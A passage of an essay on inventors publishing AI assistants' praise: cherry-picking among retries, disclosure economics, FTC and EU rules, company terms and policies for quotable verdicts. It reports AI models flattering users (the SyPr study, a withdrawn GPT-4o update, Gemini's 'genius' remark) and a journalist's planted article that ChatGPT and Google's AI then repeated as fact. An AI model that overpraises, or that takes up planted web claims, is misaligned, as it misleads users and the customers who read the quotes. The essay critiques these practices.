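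Some companies have made a product of this. Recomaze's *Is Gradient Recommended by AI?* (2026) is a certificate stating that Gradient is "#1 AI-recommended for seed funding for generative AI founders". Recomaze had entered the last six words of that claim into ChatGPT on March 30, 2026. It describes the response on the certificate as "unedited", but the text is a third-person summary saying that "the AI prioritizes Gradient". Readers can't see what ChatGPT wrote, whether it ranked Gradient first, or what reservations the response included. It is also unclear whether Gradient asked for the certificate.

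A later certificate, Recomaze's *Is ChatGPT Recommended by AI?* (2026), awards ChatGPT first place as an "AI chatbot for generating human-like text responses". It names ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini as the verifiers, so ChatGPT helped to verify its own award. Here Recomaze at least discloses that the summary is its own analysis.

Whoever chooses the category strongly influences who wins. The laptop inventor would probably do badly in "best way to extend laptop battery life" and very well in "clip-on laptop device powered by waste heat". Trying different categories until one works is another way of retrying, and the certificate would show only the last attempt.

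Both certificates carry a date and a warning that AI answers can change. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the research firm SparkToro and a partner ran prompts 2,961 times and found that ChatGPT and Google's AI search returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. How often a brand appeared across many queries was more stable than its position in the list. A certificate based on many runs could therefore be informative, but these were lists of existing brands, and verdicts on new inventions may vary more or less.

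### Feeding praise back to the models

Other assistants can find a published quote when they search the web, and the best answer the inventor received then becomes a source for their answers to other people. Many people could encounter the quote this way. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbot shopping advice, cites one count in which about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 concerned product and service recommendations.

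BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily a false claim can get into AI answers. Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put it on a personal website. "Every word is a lie," Germain wrote, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). Germain reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were soon telling users about Germain's hot-dog-eating talent. Presumably this was easier because few other websites covered the subject. A new invention is in the same position, since the inventor may have written nearly everything online about it.

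Marketing agencies now sell a slower version of this. *How We Get Clients Featured on ChatGPT and Claude* (Halevi, 2026) describes how the agency GuerrillaBuzz publishes each client's good news within 72 hours on the client's blog, X and Reddit, and in the press if the news is big enough, using the same figures each time. Halevi writes that a model then sees the milestone from "four independent angles". The angles aren't independent, because one client supplies all four, but a model that counts sources might treat them as if they were. Halevi does tell clients to publish real numbers, including losses, but the method would work just as well for praise that an inventor got from an assistant on the tenth try.

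GuerrillaBuzz isn't the only example. Seer Interactive complains in *Want to Rank in ChatGPT?* that "brute force repetition" beats original thinking at getting agencies mentioned. GenOptima, which offers "source publishing" among its services, issued a press release ranking itself first among ten AI search agencies. These companies are describing their own trade, so their accounts are evidence that the practice exists, but not that it works.

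### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied what buyers should infer from missing information and showed that, under certain conditions, a seller can't gain by withholding it.

Suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across sellers, who can prove their quality at no cost. If nobody discloses anything, buyers assume the average, 50, so every seller above 50 does better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent sellers average 25, so everyone above 25 discloses too. The silent group's average then drops to 12.5, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. Buyers who understand this assume that a silent seller's product is of the lowest quality.

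Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of how little one model costs over its lifetime. The customer should wonder about the charts the salesman didn't bring. A visitor to the laptop inventor's page should likewise assume that the rest of the verdict was less flattering than the five words quoted there, because an inventor with a glowing full answer would have linked to it.

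The argument depends on several conditions, and most of them fail here.

- Buyers have to know that the seller has something to disclose. An inventor who gets no raves in ten tries almost certainly has a weak idea, since under the earlier rates this happens to 20% of weak ideas and 0.01% of strong ones. But that inventor publishes no quote, and the page looks just like the page of somebody who never asked.
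- The seller has to be able to prove it. A link to a shared chat can show what one conversation contained, but it can't show that there weren't nine others. An inventor who really did ask only once has no way to prove it.
- Disclosure has to be free. A full conversation may reveal how the device works, and publishing it before filing a patent application could create prior art against the inventor's own claim. An honest inventor may therefore have a good reason to keep most of the chat private.
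- Buyers have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and often they don't.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last condition in a laboratory game. One player held private information and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess what it was. Informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, and someone who backs one gadget and waits a year for it gets very little feedback.

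### When nobody knows how many tries there were

Grossman and Milgrom's sellers either reveal a fact or withhold it, but an inventor with ten verdicts chooses which one to show. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) study this kind of choice by imagining a researcher who tries a treatment on one patient in Milan and another in Copenhagen, then reports only the better result. Each patient scores one point if they would have been well without the treatment, and one more if the treatment works in their city.

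Suppose all four of these possibilities are coin tosses. With a single honest trial, the top score of 2 comes up 25% of the time. That score means the treatment works in that city, while the chance that it works in the other city stays at 50%, so the expected effect across both is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. When the researcher can pick the better of two trials, a top score comes up 44% of the time but is weaker evidence, because the expected effect after seeing one is only 0.71.

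An evaluator who approves treatments only above 0.73 would have accepted an honest top score, but now has to reject every result the researcher could report. Both are worse off, even though the evaluator understands what the researcher is doing. The researcher would benefit from a rule that made it impossible to hide the second trial.

However, *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that an evaluator can sometimes learn more from the best of several results than from one random result. This happens when the random error follows a bell curve and the evaluator knows how many results there were to choose from. The highest of ten such errors is predictably high but varies less than a single error, so the evaluator can subtract the expected inflation and get a more precise estimate. With some other kinds of error, in which extremely high values are more common,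 selection makes the evidence worse.

That result might be reassuring if assistants gave finely graded scores and inventors disclosed how often they had asked. But a rave is closer to a yes or no, and readers rarely know the number of tries. The same economists found that not knowing this number tends to hurt the evaluator. At the earlier rates of 15% and 60%, if half of all inventors ask once and half ask ten times, a reader who can't tell them apart should treat any rave as favouring "strong" by about 1.7 to 1. That ratio overstates the evidence for inventors who asked ten times and greatly understates it for those who asked once, whose raves favour "strong" by 4 to 1.

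### What a chatbot's name does to readers

No experiment seems to have tested chatbot quotes chosen by a seller. The closest experiments show people the same text but vary who appears to have written it.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message, or whether they would share it.

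*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how source labels affect people's judgements of faulty arguments. Average trust in the author was 3.69 when the label named a human, 2.93 when it named an AI and 2.83 when no source was given. The last two are too close to separate, so the AI label lowered trust compared with a human label but not compared with no label. The laptop inventor may have no outside source to cite other than ChatGPT, in which case naming it probably does no harm and may do some good.

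Leaving out the AI and claiming a human author could increase trust further, since the human label earned the most trust in that study. An inventor who changes "ChatGPT thinks" to "expert analysis shows" misleads people and might also gain more of their trust.

People also disagree more than averages show. Some participants in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) trusted information less once they knew an AI had written it, while others saw no difference or trusted the AI more. Some liked the objective tone of AI answers. A short quote keeps that tone but leaves out the details that might have let a reader check the answer.

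### Don't people ignore these quotes already?

People have seen a lot of advertising, so a chatbot's compliment may strike them as worthless. Some evidence supports this. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that obvious signs of a profit motive can lower what people will pay for a product recommended by an AI, relative to one recommended by a human. Professional investors routinely check whether evidence has been selectively presented. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a checklist for investors in AI companies, lists benchmark results that appear only in pitches as a warning sign of "cherry-picked results". An investor using this checklist would probably ask to see the whole chat.

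Customers are less likely to be suspicious of praise attributed to ChatGPT, because the quote hides the profit motive behind it. A laboratory test of Di Tillio and colleagues' model, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, found that evaluators departed significantly from the theory's predictions. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the evidence, although the theory predicted that they would sometimes lose.

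Scepticism can also come late. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* describes the pamphlets for Dr. Shoop's Restorative, a patent medicine, which contained outright lies and at first increased demand. Customers then learned that any firm could make fantastic claims, whatever it was selling, and grew more sceptical until the US advertising market essentially collapsed. Their scepticism was justified, but many had already bought the tonic, and they came to distrust honest advertisers too.

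The same could happen with chatbot quotes. Someone who ignores them all won't lose money on the laptop device, but will also miss a fair quote from an inventor who asked one neutral question and got a favourable answer.

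## What law and company terms say about quoting an assistant

In the US, an inventor who quotes an assistant's praise in an advertisement is generally responsible for the claims it conveys to customers. The main rules were not written with chatbots in mind, and no court seems to have applied them to a chatbot's verdict on an invention, so applying them here relies partly on analogy.

### The film critic's review

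The closest rules are in the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which describe how the FTC interprets the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The Guides aren't law, so the agency still has to prove deception if it sues.

Whether a message counts as an endorsement depends on whose views consumers are likely to believe it reflects. For example, a film review isn't an endorsement when the critic publishes it, but an excerpt becomes one when the producer puts it in an advertisement. If the excerpt doesn't fairly reflect the substance of the review, the advertisement is deceptive.

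That covers the laptop inventor fairly well. The excerpt "a breakthrough for mobile computing" uses the assistant's exact words and reverses its conclusion.

An endorsement also can't convey a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly. If the assistant had wrongly accepted the 30% figure, the inventor could quote the whole answer accurately and still be liable for advertising a battery gain without evidence.

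A company also can't avoid liability by hiding evidence from the endorser. In another of the FTC's examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist a favourable study but withholds a larger, better one that found no significant improvement. The dermatologist calls the product "clinically proven". The company is liable for the claim, but the dermatologist, who had no reason to doubt it, is not. An inventor who ran a battery test, saw no improvement and didn't mention the result when asking the assistant would be in the company's position.

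It is less clear how the Guides apply to an inventor who asks ten times and publishes the most favourable answer in full. The FTC could argue that all ten answers together make up the assistant's opinion, and that showing only the best one distorts it. In the nearest examples, which concern customer reviews, the FTC considers it misleading for a manufacturer to forward only its favourable reviews to a review site, or for a retailer to hide every review below four stars. But those practices mislead people partly because the site appears to show what customers in general think. A single quote on a crowdfunding page doesn't obviously imply anything about the assistant's other answers.

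A disclaimer probably wouldn't stop a quote from being misleading. The FTC tested ads with a prominent "Results not typical" warning, and others with a stronger warning, and found that neither adequately stopped people from believing the results were typical. "AI can make mistakes" seems unlikely to work better. A link to the full chat is also weak, because the FTC expects online disclosures to be unavoidable and most visitors won't click.

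### Does a chatbot count as an endorser?

The Guides define an endorser as the party whose views the message appears to reflect, and that party "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". A chatbot isn't obviously any of these. An inventor could argue that people treat ChatGPT as a tool, and that quoting it is more like quoting a calculator than a critic.

The argument that a chatbot can be an endorser seems stronger, because the definition depends on what consumers are likely to believe. When the FTC adopted the current wording, it explained in a separate notice, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), that it meant to include "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements". If a made-up institute can be an endorser, a real chatbot with a famous name probably can be too. The case is clearer when an advertisement credits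 the praise to OpenAI, since OpenAI is an institution.

OpenAI's lack of involvement in the advertisement doesn't protect the inventor either. In the same notice, the FTC wrote that an advertiser who republishes a third party's praise is liable for it, even if the two have no connection.

One of the rules is hard to apply to chatbots. An advertiser may keep using an expert's or celebrity's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe the endorser still holds the view. In the FTC's example, a paint manufacturer changes its formula and has to go back to the contractor who endorsed the old one. The laptop inventor could ask the assistant again after a redesign, but the company may have replaced the model by then, and the new one may give a different opinion. With a date and model name beside the quote, readers would at least know which system gave the opinion and when.

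### Experts have to examine the product

"AI analysis confirms 30% more battery life" claims more than "ChatGPT likes it" because it presents the assistant as an expert. The Guides define an expert as someone who knows more about a subject than ordinary people do because of experience, study or training. The expert must also have used that knowledge to examine or test the product at least as thoroughly as others with the same expertise would need to in order to support the conclusion.

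In one FTC example, a doctor who has read only letters from satisfied customers, or a study of rodents, states that a drug will safely lower cholesterol by 50 points. Despite the doctor's medical training, the endorsement is likely to be deceptive because other doctors wouldn't accept that evidence. An assistant that has read only the inventor's description of a laptop clip has even less evidence.

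The amount of examination needed depends on the claim. An assistant that has only a description can't measure battery life, but with the right tools it can at least attempt a patent search. So "an AI search of US patents found no clip-on version" might be acceptable if the assistant ran the search and the page described the search's limits.

Quoting an assistant is also a problem if the inventor asked it for praise. The FTC considers reviews deceptive when a manufacturer pays customers for them on condition that they are positive, even if it discloses the payment, because the payment dictated the opinion. A chatbot isn't paid, but an instruction like "write a glowing line for my page" dictates the opinion in much the same way. Putting ChatGPT's name under the resulting advertising copy presents it as a judgement.

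### Reviews by people who don't exist

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) is narrower than the Guides but easier to enforce. It prohibits businesses from creating, selling or buying reviews and testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. The FTC confirmed that the rule covers AI-generated reviews. Courts can impose civil penalties on businesses that knew or should have known they were breaking it. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation.

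The rule probably doesn't cover a quote that the inventor openly attributes to ChatGPT, because its testimonial provisions apply to individuals, and the FTC explained that "individual" means a single human being. The rule clearly applies if the inventor attributes the same sentence to Sarah, a made-up engineer who has supposedly used the device for a month.

The FTC also chose not to prohibit every fictional speaker. It limited this part of the rule to material misrepresentations after trade associations objected that the draft would cover harmless speech. It gave virtual influencers, computer-generated characters used in marketing, as an example of what it hadn't meant to ban.

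Two FTC decisions on December 22, 2025 suggest whom the agency is more likely to pursue. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the FTC sent letters to ten unnamed companies about possible violations of the Consumer Reviews Rule, its first public step to enforce the rule. The letters were not findings that any company had broken the rule.

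On the same day, the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. The original complaint alleged that Rytr produced detailed reviews with specifics unrelated to what the user had typed, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. But according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency now concluded that the alleged facts didn't amount to a violation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the FTC's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". Under this approach, the FTC would be more likely to act against an inventor who publishes false praise than against the company whose model wrote it.

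Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported on a later FTC proposal under which AI companies could be breaking the law if their chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives". The proposal's title refers to the "suppression of accuracy", which could describe flattery, but ideology is a different problem from telling inventors what they want to hear. The policy was still a proposal in August, when Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argued that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth.

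### How many inventions did they praise?

None of these rules makes an advertiser reveal how often the endorser praises things, but US patent law does require this of invention promoters. Under the U.S. Code's *Improper and Deceptive Invention Promotion* (2023), section 297 of Title 35, they must give customers the five-year counts of positive and negative evaluations mentioned earlier.

These counts put a ceiling on what one positive evaluation can mean. Let *b* be the share of inventions that succeed and *s* the share that get a positive evaluation. Even if the promoter praised every future success, the chance that a praised invention succeeds could be no higher than

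*b* / *s*

Suppose one invention in eleven succeeds, which is the European Patent Office's rough estimate for reaching the market.

| Share of evaluations that are positive | Highest possible chance of success after a positive one |
|---|---|
| 97% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 10% | 91% |

A customer of the first promoter doesn't need to know the promoter's methods to see that the compliment is nearly worthless, because an invention had a 9.1% chance before anyone evaluated it.

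A low share of positive evaluations doesn't prove that a promoter is any good. A promoter that praised a random 20% of inventions would leave its customers with the same 9.1% chance. The U.S. Code's *Improper and deceptive invention promotion* therefore also requires the promoter to disclose how many customers it knows to have made a net profit because of its services, and how many got licence agreements. If 2 out of 500 customers made a profit, the rate is 0.4%, however encouraging the evaluations were.

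World Patent Marketing, a Florida invention promoter, shows why customers need such figures. The FTC sued it in 2017, alleging that it took about $26 million from customers and delivered almost nothing it had promised. The company advertised an advisory board of people with impressive credentials. One of them, a former US attorney, praised its ethics in a press release. In 2018 the company and its founder accepted a ban on invention promotion and a judgment of nearly $26 million, most of which the FTC agreed to suspend.

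The board members' credentials could be real and still give a customer no information about a particular invention. Under the FTC's Guides, an endorsement from an expert organisation must come from a proper evaluation, by suitable experts or against suitable standards. The Guides give the example of car parts "approved" by an impressive-sounding institute that never tested them. A chatbot's name could similarly mislead customers who assume that OpenAI's engineers looked at the laptop device.

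Section 297 probably doesn't apply to ordinary AI assistants. It covers firms that advertise help in finding a company to develop or market an invention, and an assistant that only gives an opinion doesn't do that. But an AI company could publish similar counts voluntarily. Counting favourable verdicts on inventions looks feasible, because Anthropic has already sorted a large sample of conversations by subject for its study of personal guidance.

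A company would have to count inventions rather than answers. Suppose an assistant gives a favourable verdict in 40% of conversations about inventions. The ceiling on what one verdict means would then be about 23%. But if every inventor asks three times, and the answers are independent, 78% of inventions get at least one favourable verdict to publish, and the ceiling falls to 12%. People can also ask from several accounts, or ask different companies' models, which no single company could count.

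The company would also have to define a favourable verdict and publish separate figures for each model, since a new version might give favourable verdicts more often than the last. Reporting how the inventions fared would be hardest, because a promoter has contracts and customers to contact, while an AI company usually doesn't know whether the laptop device ever went on sale. Even without those results, a statement such as "this model gave a favourable verdict on 85% of the inventions people described to it" would help readers a good deal.

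### Europe and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers dealings between businesses and consumers. Under the directive, an advertisement can be misleading even if every fact in it is correct, if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect their decision to buy. Leaving out important information can also break the rules. An advertisement that quotes an assistant accurately but omits what it said about the physics would probably fail on both grounds.

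The directive also lists practices that are always unfair. One is misrepresenting consumer reviews or social endorsements to promote a product, which fits a chatbot poorly because a chatbot isn't a consumer. Another is falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved or endorsed a product. "Approved by OpenAI" would break that rule, but "ChatGPT called it a breakthrough" would probably have to be judged under the general test.

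The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules. It prohibits fake consumer reviews, including those falsely presented as a person's genuine experience, and presenting genuine reviews in a misleading way. Since April 2025 the UK's competition regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer rules, without going to court first.

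### Quoting a model to investors

Advertising rules mostly protect customers. If the inventor sells shares, US securities law applies as well, even when the company is small and private. A crowdfunding page that offers only the device usually isn't selling securities. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits making false statements about important facts or leaving out important facts without which the seller's statements would be misleading.

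In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that this part of the rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. Never mentioning the assistant's verdict therefore doesn't by itself break it, but a founder who quotes the favourable half in a pitch deck may have to include the rest.

The founder could reply that no sensible investor relies on a word like "breakthrough". Courts often accept that argument about vague praise, which they call puffery. The argument would be much harder to make about a specific claim like "30% more battery life", which an investor could use to estimate sales.

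Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 also have to show that the founder meant to deceive them or was reckless. The saved chat could be their best evidence, because a founder who copied half of the assistant's sentence could hardly claim not to have seen the rest.

### What AI companies and Consumer Reports can enforce

AI companies generally let people publish what their assistants write. In the consumer terms that applied in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave users whatever rights the companies had in the output, and Google said it would not claim ownership of original content its tools generated. All three warned that answers could be wrong and might not represent the company's views.

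The AI companies' restrictions mostly concerned who appeared to be speaking. OpenAI prohibited users from presenting output as human-written, and Google prohibited doing so to deceive. Anthropic barred people from using its name, without written permission, in ways that implied endorsement, and OpenAI's and Google's brand rules had a similar aim. An inventor could therefore usually publish "ChatGPT called this a breakthrough", subject to advertising law. The inventor could not usually publish "endorsed by OpenAI", or "our engineers call this a breakthrough" if ChatGPT had written it.

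Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, has long barred companies from using its name or ratings in advertising without permission, partly to protect its reputation for independence. Even a manufacturer that earns its top rating needs permission to print it on the box.

The ban is harder to enforce than it seems. In 1983 the maker of Regina vacuum cleaners quoted a favourable Consumer Reports review in television commercials, along with a notice that the magazine didn't endorse products. The magazine's publisher sued and won a temporary order against the commercials, but a federal appeals court lifted it. The court thought the short quotations were probably fair use, the exception in US copyright law that lets people copy small amounts of a work for some purposes.

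An AI company would have an even weaker copyright claim, because it has already given the user its rights in the text. It could use trademark law against a false claim of endorsement, but that law generally lets people use a product's name to refer to the product. The company's simplest remedy is to close the inventor's account for breaking its terms, though that wouldn't remove the quote from the crowdfunding page.

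Consumer Reports publishes its reviews, so a customer or a rival can look up the original and point out what an advertisement left out, whether or not Consumer Reports could win in court. The laptop inventor's chat is private unless the inventor shares it, so a customer who suspects that an excerpt is misleading has nothing to compare it with.

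## What an assessment fit for quotation should say

Advertising law mostly applies after an inventor has published something. An AI company can act earlier because it trains the assistant that writes the verdict. It could aim for quotable verdicts, worded so that a stranger who sees only an excerpt still learns what the assistant concluded.

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Both companies ask for honest verdicts, but neither seems to have decided what an assistant should do when strangers may read only part of a verdict.

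### What OpenAI asks for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sorts instructions into five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override the top level, the "root" rules. These are followed by rules that OpenAI sets for particular products, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines are the weakest, because context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing.

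Before releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI had already described its aim as a model that acts as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise", a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision added examples of acknowledging the feelings of people with ungrounded beliefs without reinforcing those beliefs. Those examples would have suited Allan Brooks's case, but they came five months too late. In August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the 30% figure, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

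The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec took effect on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new Spec has five main headings, each named after a value. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because of what it thinks they would like to hear.

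An inventor who asks "What do you think of my device?" has not asked for praise, even if the message sounds hopeful. In the SyPr study, questions like this made every model overpraise more often.

The new Model Spec also includes a warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). That phrase fairly describes the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Mowshowitz finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases.

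The bigger change for quoted verdicts may be the wider group of people the model should consider. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, reports that under the new heading "Act with care", the model should consider people who use or rely on the results of its work, as well as the user. Customers who read a quoted verdict seem to fit that description. The closest the October 2025 version came was an example of a mistake in which a model shares inaccurate and damaging information about a person and social media amplifies it. That example involves an answer that spreads, but it concerns harm to somebody's reputation, not praise for an invention.

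OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) call a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The Spec is evidence of what the company wants from a verdict, but an inventor may get something different.

### What Anthropic asks for

In the current version of Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even white lies, and to avoid creating false impressions through selective framing or statements that are only technically true. Claude should also express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It may choose what to emphasise and put bad news kindly, as long as it doesn't mislead.

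These rules apply only to sincere assertions, in which Claude states something as true in its own voice. A persuasive essay or a character's lines are performative, because both sides understand that they don't express Claude's own view. If the laptop inventor asks for the best case for the device, Claude can write it without lying.

The constitution also includes an exercise for judging requests from people Claude can't identify. Claude imagines everyone who might plausibly send the same message and chooses the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Anthropic discusses this mainly for risky requests, where a few senders might mean harm, but it also works for assessments that may be quoted.

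To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 inventors send much the same message about a gadget, 100 of them publish the nicest sentence they get, and 500 people visit each page. Then 1,000 people read a full answer and 50,000 read an excerpt. The best policy for answering these inventors has to take those 50,000 readers into account, even though none of them wrote to Claude.

Neither document seems to settle how much weight such readers should get, or how far an assistant should guard against selective quotation. Quotation also blurs the distinction between sincere and performative assertions. Praise that Claude writes as advertising copy at the inventor's request is performative, but it looks sincere when it appears on the crowdfunding page under Claude's name. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree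 with the balance it has struck, so this would be a reasonable gap to raise.

### Four policies for verdicts that may become public

No company or researcher seems to have published a policy for this situation. The proposals below rest on the evidence in earlier sections, but nobody has tested them.

Advertising law makes advertisers responsible for what a quote conveys, but AI companies shouldn't rely on it alone, because a quote can mislead even when nothing has been cut. In the SyPr study, models overpraised in their full answers, which an inventor could publish whole. The law is also slow, and a customer who has waited a year for a useless gadget may never get the money back. The law is still needed to deal with sentences cut in half, made-up quotes and deleted "nots", because no wording can prevent them.

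Refusing to endorse anything, much as Consumer Reports keeps its name out of advertisements, would appeal to a cautious company but deprive inventors of useful criticism. If the assistant tells the laptop inventor only "I can't endorse products", it leaves out the most useful fact, that the 30% figure is physically impossible. The inventor of the ring-pull would get the same reply. Anyone who wants praise could still quote a compliment from earlier in the chat or use a model that gives praise more readily. The assistant should, however, refuse to claim that OpenAI or Anthropic approves of a product, since nobody at the company has looked at it.

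A third policy is to give the same verdict whether or not the user may quote it. Being generous in private and careful in public would require the assistant to know whether a verdict will be published. OpenAI conceded in the October 2025 Spec that when other companies build products on its models, the model can't know how its output relates to what an end user sees. Inventors can also lie about whether they plan to publish, or change their minds. If the assistant were warmer in one setting, anyone who wanted a rave would claim to be in that setting and publish the result. So the conclusion has to stay the same, although the tone and length can vary.

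This policy needs to cover only the assistant's verdicts. The best objection to it is that people would lose a candid private adviser, and it would be a bad rule if it covered everything the assistant writes. Someone with a half-formed idea wants to think aloud, and an assistant that writes every sentence as if it will be quoted would be dull and not much help.

In a brainstorm, the assistant can suggest ten wild uses for waste heat without judging any of them. It can also be blunt about faults, since inventors rarely publish criticism of their own work. A rival might describe an invention unfairly to the assistant and post the harsh reply, but the inventor has some protection if the assistant states which claim it is judging and on what evidence.

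The last policy is to add a short summary written for quotation. Inventors who want a quote will take one from somewhere, so the assistant might as well supply an accurate one. It shouldn't do this in every chat. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the new Spec, the model shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, and an unrequested summary for the press would be nearly as unwelcome. The summary also won't help if the paragraphs above it contain "a breakthrough for mobile computing", because the inventor will quote that instead.

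These policies work best together. The assistant should reach the same conclusion for every audience, and offer a summary when the user mentions a web page, a pitch or the press. The only thing it should refuse to do is speak for its developer. Advertising law can address any misquotation that still occurs.

Some inventors will find this paternalistic, since they are adults and the page is theirs. The Spec has a useful example, which Mowshowitz quotes, of a user about to send an angry email they might later regret. The model can mention that risk, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. Likewise, the assistant can warn the inventor that customers will take a line as support for the 30% claim. The inventor still decides what to publish, but the assistant doesn't have to supply a false verdict.

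### The parts of a quotable sentence

Each part of a quotable sentence prevents a mistake that readers could otherwise make.

- The specific claim. "Great idea" could answer any of the inventor's three questions, but "The clip adds seven minutes" can only answer one.
- What the assistant checked, and when. A blank search is much weaker evidence than it sounds, and the model or the product may have changed since.
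- The main limitation, in the same sentence as the praise. If it comes three paragraphs later, most readers of the quote will never see it.
- For a forecast, a probability and the base rate. A 20% chance sounds poor until the reader learns that about 7% of the inventions in the Canadian programme reached the market.
- What would change the verdict. This is mostly for the inventor, who can then go and do it, but it also shows strangers that the verdict depends on evidence.

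A sentence about the clip's sales might read: "Judging only from the inventor's description in December 2026, ChatGPT put the clip's chance of reaching the market at 3%, compared with 7% for inventions in one Canadian programme, and would raise that after 500 paid pre-orders." The 3% and the 500 are made up. This sentence has all five parts, but it is much too long for a crowdfunding page, so the inventor will shorten it.

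The quoted sentence should keep the claim, the limitation and any numbers together. What the assistant checked and the date can go in the credit under the quote, where film posters put the critic's name, as in "ChatGPT, December 2026, from a written description". The assistant can explain in the next sentence what would change the verdict.

Word order also affects how easily an assessment can be misquoted. An inventor can turn "The clip is neatly designed, but it can't add 30%" into praise by quoting only the words before the comma. "The clip can't add 30%, however neat its design" is harder to cut, although a small edit would still produce "neat design". The safest course is to leave out any praise that goes further than the conclusion, including conditional praise. "If tests confirmed this, it would be a breakthrough" is accurate, but it puts "breakthrough" in an answer about a device that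 doesn't work. Gemini's remark to Brooks that his theory "wouldn't just be genius" had the same fault.

An assistant that worries about being quoted might also overcorrect by hedging everything. Users dislike that, and OpenAI advertised a March 2026 update to ChatGPT partly as reducing unnecessary caveats in response to feedback. Most hedges also give no information about the invention. "Success depends on many factors" is true of both the ring-pull and the laptop clip, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. An assistant can drop any caveat that would fit every invention equally well and keep those specific to the one it is judging.

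### The laptop device, three ways

A simple way to test an answer is to take its most favourable ten-word stretch and consider what a stranger would conclude from that alone. Here are three answers to the laptop inventor.

A flattering assessment might read, "This brilliant device could give laptops 30% more battery life, and the market for accessories is huge. Independent tests would be a sensible next step."

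An evasive assessment might read, "The device is an interesting new approach with real potential, although its success will depend on engineering, cost and demand. An expert could advise you further."

The quotable assessment reads, "A 30% gain from waste heat is impossible at the temperatures described. This clip might add as much as seven minutes per charge. I calculated this from a written description and have not tested the clip. A hotter laptop would raise the limit, but a 30% gain would need a surface at about 114°C."

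| Answer | Best ten words | What a customer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "This brilliant device could give laptops 30% more battery life" | It works as advertised |
| Evasive | "The device is an interesting new approach with real potential" | It is new and will probably work |
| Quotable | "This clip might add up to seven minutes per charge" | It does very little |

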